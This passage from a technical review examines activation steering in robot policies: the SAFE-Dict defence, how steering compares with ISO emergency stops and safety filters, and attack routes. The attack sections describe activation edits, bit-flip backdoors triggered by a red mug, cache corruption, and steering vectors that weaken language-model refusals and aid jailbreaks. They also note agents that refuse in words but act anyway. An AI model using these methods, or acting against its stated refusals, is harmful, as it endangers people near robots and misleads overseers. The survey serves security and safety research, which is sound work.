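The SAFE-Dict paper's figures for the prompt-based defence have a similar problem, caused by a one-column shift. The paper gives a task success rate of 29.8% and a safe success rate of 67.9%. In Lu and colleagues' results for the largest Qwen2.5-VL model, 29.8% is the safe success rate and 67.9% is the share of safety conditions met. The remaining numbers are shifted in the same way. The true task success rate was 49.1%, so the safety prompt reduced task success much less than the SAFE-Dict paper suggests.

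SAFE-Dict's task success rate of 59.2% is plausible, because it rises towards the undefended level when the settings weaken the defence. If it is correct, the safe success rate is at most 59.2%, so the published safe success rate can't be right. The true rate could still be a large improvement on 27.3%.

### Hazards that exist only in words

Libero-Harm changes the instructions of the original LIBERO tasks but keeps their action sequences and physics. A robot asked to move a "poisoned" mug, for example, makes an ordinary movement already in LIBERO. An attack therefore succeeds when the policy completes a familiar task despite a dangerous word in the instruction.

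A filter that reads the instruction might catch many of these cases without changing the policy, but Wen and colleagues didn't test one on Libero-Harm. The safety warning is a weak comparison, because it tells policies to refuse when they can output only movements. It may also work partly because extra text disrupts the policies. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT completed 19 of 20 runs with plain instructions but none of 560 runs in which the instruction included a reason, harmful or harmless.

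The same study found that text filters rarely catch harm that an instruction only implies. Karne and Balaji gave $\pi_{0.5}$ five ordinary kitchen tasks with harmful reasons attached, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. The robot did the task in at least 95% of runs, however openly the instruction stated the harm. Three text filters flagged 92% to 98% of the bluntest versions but at most 6% of those that only implied the harm. Human readers recognized the harmful intent in 82% of the versions that only implied it.

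Implied harm would probably be difficult for SAFE-Dict too, because cream cheese, a bowl and a dog are all harmless concepts that become dangerous only in combination. Karne and Balaji couldn't reliably detect harmful instructions from the policy's activations. A linear classifier separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in the vision-language model underlying $\pi_{0.5}$, but it did less well after robot training, especially on implied harm. As an alarm on $\pi_{0.5}$, it flagged only 12% to 16% of harmful instructions.

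That classifier read activations at the instruction's words, whereas SAFE-Dict reads the last layer before an action, so the result doesn't apply exactly. A dictionary may also do better when the instruction names a dangerous object. But Libero-Harm mostly tests this easier case, and only some of its hazards depend on a combination, such as a metal mug in a microwave.

### What weakening a concept does to the robot

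SAFE-Dict's edit weakens a concept without adding a command to stop or a safer goal. If it removed only the idea of poison from "put the poisoned white mug on the plate", the robot should still put the mug on the plate. But the attack success rate on Libero-Harm fell so far that the edit must also disturb something the movement depends on. For example, the dictionary may treat "poisoned mug" as one concept, so that weakening it also impairs the policy's ability to locate the mug.

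Tests with different harm weights fit this explanation. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the weights among the harmful concepts, the attack success rate on Libero-Harm was only 13.1%. When they gave every concept the same weight, including harmless ones like "bowl", the rate was 8.4%, almost as low as with the original weights. The method can apparently block these tasks even when the weights don't indicate which concepts are dangerous. They didn't report success on harmless LIBERO tasks with the altered weights, which would show how much of the blocking comes from general disruption. On IS-Bench, giving every concept the same weight reduced task success from 59.2% to 52.1%.

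In another test, by contrast, the team weakened one concept at a time (knife, scissors, bleach bottle or gasoline) and compared tasks in which it was dangerous with similar harmless ones. Attack success fell by an average of 57 points, while success on the harmless tasks fell by only 1.4 points. But the software makes an edit only when the harm score passes the threshold, and some of the harmless tasks didn't involve the concept at all, so it may rarely have made an edit in those. The small loss is therefore good evidence that the threshold is selective, but weaker evidence about how an edit affects a robot's movements. A more demanding test would use only safe tasks with dangerous objects, such as putting a bleach bottle away in a cupboard.

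Whether steering works may also depend on which layer is edited. Srivastava and Aqlan tried to make OpenVLA switch to another task by editing its activations. Adding a fixed vector at layer 8 worked in 12 of 18 runs. At layers 12 to 20, fixed vectors and edits made before the first action token failed in all 158 runs. From layer 16 onwards, the robot switched only when the researchers replaced the activations for every action token with those from a run with the other instruction. At layer 24, this worked in 15 of 18 runs.

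SAFE-Dict edits the last layer, well past the point where simple edits stopped working. The paper also doesn't specify whether the edit applies to every action token. Both sets of results can be right, because any large enough disturbance can block a task, which makes blocking easier than switching to another task. Together, the results suggest that SAFE-Dict is more likely to interfere with the robot's movement than to give it a safer goal. Nobody has tested this directly, and there were few runs per setting.

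### What did the arm do next?

Wen and colleagues report whether the robot completed the hazardous task, but not how it moved after an edit, and they did not test a physical robot. The arm could have stopped, moved the wrong object or dropped the one it was holding. Liu and colleagues found that robots blocked from finishing a task sometimes dropped objects.

A low completion rate can also hide near misses. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared harmless tasks with dangerous ones that need almost the same movements, such as inserting an object into a safe slot or an electrical socket. It recorded whether the robot approached the relevant object, whether it reached a point just before the harm became irreversible, and whether it finished the task.

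In the socket task, the policies NORA and VLA-Adapter finished in 34% and 36% of runs, but NORA reached the critical point in 62% of runs and VLA-Adapter in only 46%. Judged by completion alone, NORA would look like the safer policy. SAFE-Dict's 7.8% could likewise leave out runs that reached a critical point without finishing, and recording these stages in simulation would be an easy way to check.

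SAFE-Dict's speed is also largely untested. Li and colleagues warn that a defence that adds delay can make a correct decision arrive too late, and SAFE-Dict has to solve a small optimization problem each time it reads an activation. The SAFE-Dict paper reports timing only for the LLaVA planner, which took about 312 seconds per episode with the defence and 328 without. That suggests the defence adds little delay to a slow planner, but it doesn't show whether a VLA could maintain its control rate.

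### Compared with other defences

Chen and colleagues tested two alternatives on the same kind of problem. One is a separate vision-language model that monitors the scene and makes the robot hold still if the task looks dangerous. It caught 77% of hazards on average and wrongly flagged 10% of safe cases. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but missed every case of property damage, such as throwing away valuables.

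The other alternative is to retrain the policy on examples of backing away from dangerous tasks. In simulation, retraining cut the share of dangerous tasks that $\pi_0$ completed from 33% to 4%, and the share in which it reached the critical point from 61% to 6%. On a physical Franka arm, with 100 trials per condition, completion of dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks went from 46.0% to 47.4%. The retrained policies still struggled in simulation when the safe and dangerous versions of a task looked alike, as when the robot hands something to a baby.

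The evidence for retraining is therefore stronger than the evidence for SAFE-Dict, because it includes tests on a physical robot and a check for near misses. SAFE-Dict is more convenient, since an operator can add a concept or change the threshold without retraining the policy, and can see which concepts triggered an edit.

External filters are also easy to change, but they let more through than SAFE-Dict. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them with the same planner against five kinds of jailbreak, including BadRobot and RoboPAIR. Without a filter, the harmful outcome occurred in 47.7% of episodes. Llama Guard 3 Vision reduced this to 20.1% when it checked only the instruction text, and to 28.6% when it also saw an image of the scene. No filter was best on all three of safety, usefulness and speed. The comparison with SAFE-Dict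 is only rough, because the study didn't include it and SAFE-Dict's lower rates on BadRobot come from different planners.

### Limits on activations in language models

Work on language models offers a more precise kind of edit. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction $v$ that separates a model's usual helpful persona from other characters it can play. Its method, activation capping, sets a minimum $\tau$ for how far activations point in that direction:

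$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Capping changes an activation only if it is below the minimum, and then raises it exactly to the minimum. SAFE-Dict instead reduces the score by a fixed percentage, regardless of the resulting value. Capping also moves the activation towards a known good state, while SAFE-Dict only weakens bad concepts.

The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of a large sample of responses and capped eight neighbouring layers in Qwen 3 32B and sixteen in Llama 3.3 70B. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A robot equivalent would need a direction for safe behaviour in general, and it isn't clear that VLAs have one. The classifier results from Karne and Balaji suggest that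 robot training may weaken what the policy inherits from its language model.

Thresholds can also fail outside the conditions in which researchers set them. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the analysis of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. In English, the model's ordinary state was above the minimum, so capping did not change it. In the other 30 languages it was below the minimum, so the same setting would have edited ordinary responses.

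SAFE-Dict has a comparable problem on new tasks. Wen and colleagues took a dictionary built for IS-Bench and used it on Libero-Harm without changing any settings. Attack success fell from 73.4% to 27.6%, but a dictionary built for Libero-Harm reduced it to 10.9%. This test used the Qwen2.5-VL planner, so it doesn't show how well a dictionary would transfer between tasks on a VLA.

### Hazards and attackers outside the tests

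An operator in a new building would face the same difficulty, since the dictionary covers only hazards that someone has anticipated. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that SAFE-Dict may miss new or rare hazards, and that perception errors, unstable control and unexpected physical contact are outside its scope. If the camera system mistakes a bottle of bleach for water, the concept "bleach" may never appear in the activations. There is also no dangerous concept to weaken if the arm swings into a person while carrying a harmless bowl.

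The paper also doesn't test an attacker who knows how the defence works. Without write access, such an attacker could try to get around it by describing a dangerous object in unfamiliar words, or by splitting a task into steps that each score below 0.85. BadRobot and RoboPair disguise harmful requests, but the paper reports no attack designed to keep the harm score low.

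## Could steering serve as an emergency override?

Steering can't replace an emergency stop, because it depends on the same network and computer that may have failed, and nobody has shown that it works reliably enough. It might still help when a robot is doing the wrong thing and there is time to correct it, especially if a sudden stop would be dangerous.

### What an emergency stop must do

The main international standard on emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). It requires that a single human action, such as pressing a button, trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing. It must stay active until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

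The stop must also create no additional hazards and need no further action from the operator. The operator shouldn't have to consider the consequences before pressing the button, and this requirement matters a great deal for steering.

A second standard, IEC 60204-1, or IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), covers the electrical side. The equipment makers Schneider Electric and Eaton summarise its three stop categories:

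- A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, so the machine coasts to a halt or mechanical brakes slow it down.
- A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to a halt, then cuts the power.
- A category 2 stop also slows the machine under power, but leaves the power on afterwards so that the motors can hold its position.

An emergency stop uses stop category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. Eaton warns against using category 2 to switch off a machine in a dangerous situation.

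Standards also specify how reliable a safety function must be. ISO 13849-1 grades these functions from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e, and a related standard uses safety integrity levels (SIL). The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, assigns each function a default level. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default is PL c or SIL 1 for an emergency stop and the higher PL d or SIL 2 for a protective stop, which a safety device such as a light curtain triggers. An override that software triggered automatically would resemble a protective stop, so it would probably have to meet the higher level.

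These levels correspond to measurable failure rates. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview published before the standard was final, lists fewer than $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour as one option for SIL 2. That limit is about one dangerous failure in 258 years of continuous operation.

### How steering compares

An emergency stop should work even when the robot's normal controller has failed. A steering edit runs inside the policy, so it needs the policy's computer, software and camera images. If the computer freezes, there are no activations to edit. If the policy is behaving erratically, the edit still relies on that policy to turn the changed activations into a sensible movement.

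The effect of a steering edit depends on how billions of learned parameters respond to it, so engineers can't test it separately from the policy, as they can a speed limit written as an explicit rule. The problem is this dependence rather than the use of software, since the part of the 2025 standard that covers the robot itself, ISO's *Robotics*, includes software-based limits on motion.

Steering also leaves the robot in a less certain state than a category 1 stop, which leaves the arm stationary with the power off. After a steering edit, the policy keeps issuing movement commands, and an edit that is too strong can leave it unable to do any task properly. Even the policy that Liu and colleagues retrained to hold its position became less reliable the longer it had to do so.

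An operator would also have to check whether the edit suited the scene, and an emergency stop can't require that kind of judgment. For example, the activations that Grant and colleagues copied from a recording made the arm reach for an object's old position.

Failure rates are harder to compare, because safety engineers count dangerous failures per hour and steering studies count failures per attempt. For a rough conversion, suppose a technician tests a stop once a year and repairs any fault. With a failure rate of $\lambda = 4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour and $T = 8{,}760$ hours between tests, the average share of time during which the stop is broken is

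$$\frac{\lambda T}{2} = \frac{4.43 \times 10^{-7} \times 8{,}760}{2} \approx 0.002 .$$

An operator who pressed the button at a random moment would find it broken about one time in 500. To show with 95% confidence that a steering edit fails no more often than that, researchers would need about 1,500 trials without a failure, in conditions that resemble real emergencies. One of the tests by Grant and colleagues had no failures in 26 trials, which is still compatible with a failure rate of about 11%.

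### How far the arm travels before an edit takes effect

An edit made just after a chunk of movements begins cannot take effect until the next chunk. If a chunk has 50 movements and the arm executes 50 per second, the delay is one second. In that time, the arm travels 25 centimetres if it is moving at 0.25 metres per second, the most that ISO 10218 allows for its "reduced speed" function. At 1 metre per second, it travels a metre.

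The policy can shorten the wait by computing a new chunk before the old one ends, as the faster $\pi_0$ robots do after 25 movements. Alternatively, other software can discard the remaining movements as soon as the operator switches on the edit. The arm then waits only for the next computation, which takes 73 milliseconds for $\pi_0$.

| When the edit takes effect | Longest wait | Travel at 0.25 m/s | Travel at 1 m/s |
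|---|---|---|---|
| After the full chunk | 1 s | 25 cm | 1 m |
| After half the chunk | 0.5 s | 12.5 cm | 50 cm |
| After discarding the chunk and computing a new one | 0.073 s | 1.8 cm | 7.3 cm |

These distances leave out the operator's reaction time and the braking distance, and the first two rows also leave out the computing time. If the policy runs on a separate computer, a slow network connection would increase all the distances.

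The last row assumes that the arm keeps moving during the computation. If the software instead held the arm still as soon as it discarded the chunk, the arm would stop without any steering, and the edit would affect only what the robot does next.

### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power can itself cause an accident. For example, a magnetic gripper that loses power drops whatever it is holding. Under ISO 13850, devices such as magnetic chucks and brakes may have to keep running during an emergency stop. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 robot standards also require a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift, and this stop should not release the load unintentionally. Engineers can therefore often prevent a dropped load without changing what the policy does.

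A robot pouring hot water from a jug is a harder case, because it can't simply hold still. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that companies should define in advance the approved ways to end each action, then test the robot by withdrawing its permission at random points and comparing its behavior with the plan.

The same article distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. A robot may be doing something safe that it is no longer allowed to do. It may then have time to tilt the jug back and put it down, so letting the policy respond makes more sense than it would if someone's hand were in the way.

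Two-legged robots pose the problem most sharply, because they need power to stay upright. A category 0 stop could make one fall immediately, and a category 1 stop could make it fall once the power goes off. A category 2 stop would let it keep its balance, but that is the category to avoid in dangerous situations. If a 60-kilogram robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, it releases

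$$60 \times 9.81 \times 0.7 \approx 412\ \text{joules},$$

more than 50 times the energy of a 0.75-kilogram bottle falling 1 metre.

No ISO standard covered the industrial versions of these machines when ISO began work on one. In its proposal, ISO noted that the existing rules for industrial robots don't address the risks of mobility, although companies were already using such machines. The resulting standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics* page for the standard still listed it as a committee draft under consultation. The draft excludes homes and other non-industrial settings, and a separate second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their workplaces.

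A two-legged robot therefore needs a way to stop that keeps the power on for a while, but this doesn't have to involve steering. Balance requires much faster corrections than a VLA usually provides. A simple model treats the robot as a point mass at height $l$ above its feet. If it starts at rest with a lean of $\theta_0$ and nothing corrects it, the lean grows as

$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right).$$

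With $l = 0.9$ metres, a lean of 1 degree grows to about 14 degrees after one second, the duration of one chunk in the example above.

A separate motion controller can react much sooner. China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect in April 2027. The Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the standards call for a robot to recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds. They recommend a cycle of at most 1 millisecond for controlling individual joints.

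A controller this fast could run a scripted crouch without the policy. But the script wouldn't account for a child or a flight of stairs next to the robot. A policy with visual input could help choose where to crouch or sit down, and steering might cause it to do so. No published study appears to have tested this.

### An edit that an operator switches on

The closest real-world test of a steering override involved a lost robot. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* used AwareVLN, a navigation model that can either write out its reasoning or choose an action directly. In simulation, the model wrote out its reasoning in 12% of its decisions with the camera it was trained on, but in 3% with a lower fisheye camera like the one on the real robot.

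The reasoning was restored with a steering vector built from moments when the model reasoned and moments when it acted directly. The vector was added at one layer while the model computed its first output token. At a strength of 1, the model reasoned in 55% of decisions, and at a strength of 4 it always did. Random vectors never raised the rate above 3%.

In the real-world trials, which covered 8 scenes and 12 instructions, an operator switched on the edit at a strength of 3 after the robot had gone wrong. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, which would fit a total of 43 trials. If so, the robot succeeded alone in 16, recovered after the edit in another 16, and failed in 11. It therefore recovered in 16 of the 27 trials in which it had gone wrong, but with so few trials, the true recovery rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 75%.

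Encouragingly, an edit built entirely in simulation, with a different camera, helped a real robot after it had already gone wrong. But the operators were trying to get the robot to its destination, not to stop it before it hit someone. Reasoning also takes time that an emergency may not allow.

The researchers acknowledge that automatic triggering remains unsolved. This alone doesn't rule out steering as an override, because an emergency stop button also depends on a person noticing the failure. The more serious problem is that the edit apparently failed in 11 of the 27 trials where the robot needed it.

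### Holding still and correcting movements from outside

Software outside the policy can also intervene by replacing or adjusting the policy's commands. Chen and colleagues tested such a guard in HazardArena. A vision-language model judges each planned action after receiving the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the action, such as "insert" or "pour". If the model rejects the action, the software replaces the policy's command with zero motion.

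The guard has its own network, so it can still work when the policy makes a bad choice. Its main weakness as an emergency measure is that it's slow. One decision takes 1.17 seconds with the smallest judge and 3.04 seconds with the largest, so the robot doesn't wait for one at each step. The software runs the judge at the start of the task and about every 20 steps after that, and uses the latest decision in between. At 15 steps per second, 20 steps last only 1.3 seconds, so the largest judge couldn't finish one decision before the next was due. An arm moving at 1 metre per second could travel about 3 metres before that judge responded to a new hazard.

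The hold command has limits too. Chen and colleagues apply it mainly before harm becomes nearly irreversible, because stopping later can be physically unstable. Their version can also open the gripper, which would drop anything the robot was holding. With the gripper closed, the command resembles a category 2 stop, since the motors stay on and hold the arm in place. In the team's own hardware experiments, a person supervised every trial with an emergency stop within reach, so the team didn't rely on software for safety.

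A safety filter works faster and makes smaller changes. It measures the distance $h$ between the robot and an obstacle and limits how quickly that distance can shrink. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$\dot h \ge -k\,h ,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the distance changes and $k$ is a constant. With $k = 2$ per second, a gripper 10 centimetres from an obstacle may approach it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. At 1 centimetre, the limit is 0.02. If the policy commands an approach at 0.5 metres per second from 10 centimetres away, the filter reduces it to 0.2. It leaves movements that already satisfy the rule alone.

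Like Buurmeijer and colleagues' linear steering method, the filter makes the smallest change that meets a limit. But it changes the commanded movement, and engineers can model the effect on the arm much more easily than they can predict a network's response to an edit.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter on a physical Franka arm in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. The robot had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in its usual path. The team tested two policies, each trained on three kinds of demonstrations. Ordinary demonstrations took the direct route, varied ones took curved or offset paths with no obstacle in the way, and avoidance ones went around or over an obstacle. Each result in the table is a percentage of 20 runs. In the last two columns, the first number is for the sponge task and the second is for the drawer.

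| Demonstrations and filter | No collision | Task success, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Task success, GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0 | 30 / 45 | 35 / 70 |
| Ordinary, with filter | 100 | 5 / 5 | 40 / 40 |
| Varied, with filter | 100 | 65 / 75 | 75 / 70 |
| Avoidance, with filter | 100 | 75 / 90 | 75 / 90 |

The filter prevented every collision, but $\pi_{0.5}$ then almost never finished its task. Huang and colleagues explain that the filter pushes the arm into positions missing from the ordinary demonstrations, where the policy has not learned how to continue. Training on more varied paths largely solved this. It also helped across tasks. When the team added avoidance demonstrations from the sponge task to ordinary ones from the drawer task, success on the drawer task rose from 5% to 65%.

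The filter was still needed after better training. When the researchers switched it off in the sponge task, $\pi_{0.5}$ avoided collisions in 80% of runs after varied training and 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. Learned behavior can help a policy keep working after a correction, but it was a poor substitute for the correction. The same could well be true of steered behavior.

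The filter also has blind spots. It relies on an object detector and a depth camera to find the obstacle, so it can't protect something they miss. It models only the end of the arm, so the elbow could still hit someone. And because it considers only distances, it wouldn't stop a robot from pouring bleach into a drinking glass.

### Which layer could steering fill?

The emergency stop and the protective stop have to remain independent of the policy, so steering can't fill either role. A filter is a better choice for limits on distance or speed. Steering could be a layer above the stops and the filter, used as a first response when the robot is doing the wrong task but nobody is in immediate danger.

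Suppose a robot is carrying a pan of hot soup to the wrong table. The operator switches on an activation edit meant to make it put the pan down nearby, and separate software slows the arm to 0.25 metres per second. If the pan isn't down after two seconds, or if someone comes close, a protective stop halts the arm and the gripper stays closed. The arm can move 50 centimetres in those two seconds, so the robot needs at least that much free space plus its braking distance. A failed edit would waste two seconds, but the safety of people nearby wouldn't depend on the edit working.

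Steering would also have to work better than simpler ways of ending the task. A scripted hold is easier to test and good enough for many objects. A new instruction such as "put the pan down" needs no access to the policy's neural network, although policies often ignore instructions that change partway through a task. Steering would be most useful when the safe way to finish depends on the scene, such as when the robot has to find a clear surface for the pan.

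## How could activation steering be used to attack a robot?

Someone who can change a robot's activations can very likely stop it from doing its job. They may also be able to slow it down, lower its arm or make it drop what it is holding. Making it perform a specific harmful action is harder. No published attack on a physical robot appears to have worked by editing activations, so most of the evidence comes from steering experiments with harmless aims, from attacks on robots' weights and cameras, and from language models.

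### Four positions an attacker could be in

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo et al., 2026) sorts attackers by what they can access. A black-box attacker can give the robot instructions, move objects and watch what the robot does. A white-box attacker can also access the model's weights or internal representations. A system-level attacker can access the network, login credentials or cloud services around the model.

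For steering, it also matters whether an attacker can change a model's internals or only read them. Several robot policies have public weights, so anyone can study their activations at home, but that doesn't let them alter the activations in someone else's robot. Four positions are therefore worth separating:

- **An intruder** has write access to the running policy.
- **A supplier** provides a steering vector, or the data behind one, that an operator then installs.
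- **An outsider with a copy of the model** can study its activations but can change only what the real robot sees or hears.
- **An ordinary user** can only give instructions.

### What an intruder could do

An intruder can disrupt a robot's task by changing a single activation. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one number among the roughly 2.5 million activations at each layer of OpenVLA-OFT. They first tested how much changing each position at four depths in the network altered the commanded movement. They then picked one position per depth and ran the policy from 200 starting scenes, repeating the edit at every prediction. Small changes to the number left task success near normal. Large enough changes at the early positions reduced it, while the deeper positions were less sensitive.

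The team chose those positions because they were sensitive, and most single edits have much less effect. When Zhao and colleagues set each of 4,096 channels near the network's visual input to zero, one at a time, the average movement changed by about 0.001 or less, on a scale where they treat 0.05 as potentially damaging. An intruder would therefore need a copy of the model to find a sensitive position, or would have to use a cruder edit such as strong clamping, which made OpenVLA fail almost completely.

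Controlling how the robot moves is harder than stopping it from finishing. The experiments with harmless aims suggest what an intruder might manage:

- **Height.** Clamping word-matched neurons has lowered a physical arm's path but not raised it, so an intruder could plausibly bring an arm closer to a table or a hand.
- **Speed.** Slowing an arm has worked better than speeding it up. An intruder might not need smooth control, however, since even the abrupt bursts that strong clamping seems to cause could hurt someone.
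- **Grip.** The linear edits that controlled a simulated gripper almost perfectly should also make a robot let go of a bottle it is carrying. Nobody seems to have tested this as an attack.

The best evidence that an intruder could choose the robot's task comes from Grant and colleagues, who made a physical robot arm switch tasks by overwriting its policy's activations with recorded ones. They wanted to understand the policy, but an intruder could use the same technique.

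The intruder would need a recording of the policy doing the harmful task, so the attack couldn't make the robot do anything the policy can't already do. The scene would also have to match the recording, because the steered arm doesn't adjust to objects that have moved. The attack would therefore work better in a factory cell where every part sits in the same place than in a kitchen. No study has shown an edit that makes a robot strike a particular person, or do anything else that depends on tracking a moving target.

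The main defence is to keep intruders out of the computer that runs the policy. The next is to limit what a compromised policy can do. A separate speed limit or collision filter applies to a steered policy as much as to a normal one if it runs somewhere the intruder can't reach, but neither would stop the robot from dropping a bottle.

### Changing the weights instead

An intruder might prefer to alter the model's weights, because that change lasts until someone reloads the model.

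Attackers may also be able to change weights without permission to write to them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads nearby memory so intensively that bits it isn't allowed to change flip. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many flips it takes to disable a robot policy. On LIBERO-Spatial, three chosen flips took OpenVLA from 88% task success to none in 50 runs, while 300 random flips left it at 80%. Policies that produce movements by flow matching took about 100 to 300 chosen flips to disable.

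They also tested a physical six-jointed arm running $\pi_{0.5}$. With the equivalent of 100 chosen flips, it completed none of 20 trials, compared with 14 of 20 normally and 16 of 20 with random flips. The team made these changes in software rather than by attacking the memory of the robot's computer, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could make them. Earlier hardware attacks have produced about as many flips as the more vulnerable policies need, but Gao and colleagues don't claim this for the 100 to 300 that flow matching needs.

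Activations are exposed to the same kind of fault. Transformers cache intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. *CacheTrap* (2025) reports that flipping one bit of this cache while a language model runs can reliably produce a chosen output. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (2025) lists compromised software and badly configured shared servers as ways an attacker might reach the cache.

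Because $\pi_0$ reuses its backbone's results for a whole chunk of movements, one fault in those results could spoil the chunk. But the model replaces the results within a second, so the attacker would have to keep repeating the fault. The weights therefore look like the better target for an attacker who relies on memory faults.

Zhao and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used 68 bit flips to build a backdoor, a hidden fault that stays inactive until a trigger appears. The changed weights disturb the activations very little until a certain object appears in the camera image, which in effect switches on a large steering edit. Across two policies and four LIBERO suites, the attack success rate was 90% to 100%, and task success without the trigger fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. In the most detailed tests, the trigger was a red mug. Task success stayed at 94% or more with green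 mugs but fell to between 65% and 83% with orange ones, so a similar object could set off the backdoor by accident. The attack only makes tasks fail and doesn't let the attacker choose what the robot does instead.

Operators can partly defend a robot's weights against tampering. When Gao and colleagues shielded 3.1% of the weights in a policy that outputs movements directly, the policy still succeeded in 60% of runs after 100 chosen bit flips. An operator can also compare the stored weights with a trusted copy. Neither measure would reveal a steering edit, because steering doesn't change the weights.

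### Robots with a language model as planner

A language model that plans for a robot can refuse dangerous requests, but an attacker could try to remove its ability to refuse. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robot security, cites a demonstration in which researchers used words alone to get two language-model-controlled robots, a Clearpath Jackal and a Unitree Go2, to behave harmfully.

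Editing activations can also weaken refusals, even when the edit has nothing to do with safety. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots 100 harmful requests that they normally refused every time. Adding a vector in a random direction raised the rate of harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. The rate averaged 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B across all requests and 1,000 random directions. The edits were mild, lowering Llama's score on a general knowledge test by less than one point.

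An average of 4.6% understates what a persistent attacker could do. If each attempt were independent, 50 random edits would include at least one success with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.046)^{50} \approx 0.91 .$$

But the rate varied widely by topic. On Llama, it was 13% for fraud and 0.1% for economic harm. At 0.1%, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once.

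Steering with meaningful directions was about as risky as steering with random ones. Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, and 817 of them made it comply with at least one harmful request. The most effective features represented harmless concepts such as "brand identity" or "providing a list of options", so an operator couldn't spot a dangerous edit from its label.

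Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors meant to change traits such as sycophancy or openness in six language models. Combined with simple jailbreak prompts, these vectors raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without jailbreak prompts, the change was usually less than 15 points, but steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the rate from 4% to 42%. With a jailbreak prompt as well, the rate reached 80%.

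The proposed explanation is that some steering vectors happen to point partly against a direction in language models' activations that earlier research had closely tied to refusing. In five of the six models, a vector's alignment with this refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on one type of jailbreak. Removing the vector's component along that direction consistently reduced the effect.

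Korznikov and colleagues found almost none of this overlap in their harmful features. Both results can be right, because the vectors came from different sources. A random vector with 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's activations, typically has a cosine similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ with any fixed direction. It must therefore weaken refusals in some other way, perhaps by disturbing the computation that decides whether to refuse. Removing the refusal direction from a vector that hardly contains it would change almost nothing, so it would be a weak defence against such vectors.

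### When the operator does the steering

An intruder with access to the planner's computer could replace its plans directly, so random edits are a clumsy attack. The findings are more worrying for operators, who may weaken a planner's safeguards by steering it for some ordinary purpose.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Steering Externalities*. The developer steers the model, and the attacker is an ordinary user who can't see or change the edit. One edit made three chatbots less likely to refuse harmless requests, and one of them, Gemma, went from refusing 18% of these requests to refusing 1%. The other edit made the chatbots answer in JSON, a structured text format that software can read, and raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points across the three models. But both edits also made the models easier to jailbreak. The success rates of automated attacks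 that keep rewording a harmful request rose above 80%, and in some cases to almost 99%.

The team attributes this to the first few words of the answer. A refusal usually begins with a recognizable phrase, such as an apology. A model steered towards compliance or JSON is less likely to start that way, and once it has begun a normal answer, it tends to continue.

The JSON result may be the most relevant to robotics, because planners often must send commands in a fixed format that other software can execute. A developer could reasonably use steering to make the format more reliable without thinking of it as a safety change. The only defence that covers all these cases is to repeat the safety tests with steering on, including jailbreaks that adapt to the steered model.

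All three studies tested chatbots, so applying them to robots is an inference that could overstate or understate the danger. A planner's harmful text may never lead to harmful movement. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the planner must accept the request and produce a workable plan, and the robot must be able to carry it out. An object may be out of reach, or the robot may lack the skill. If a jailbreak worked 80% of the time, half of the resulting plans were executable and the robot completed 70% of those, the harmful outcome would occur in 28% of attempts. Counting every non-refusal by the model as a physical success therefore overstates the danger.

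An agent's text can also understate the effect of an attack if the agent declines a request in words but carries it out anyway. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) therefore scores the commands that language-model agents send to their tools separately from what they write.

Most VLAs, by contrast, have little refusal behavior to weaken, as Karne and Balaji's tests of $\pi_{0.5}$ showed. An attacker who can type instructions to such a robot doesn't need an activation edit that removes refusals.

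### Poisoned steering data

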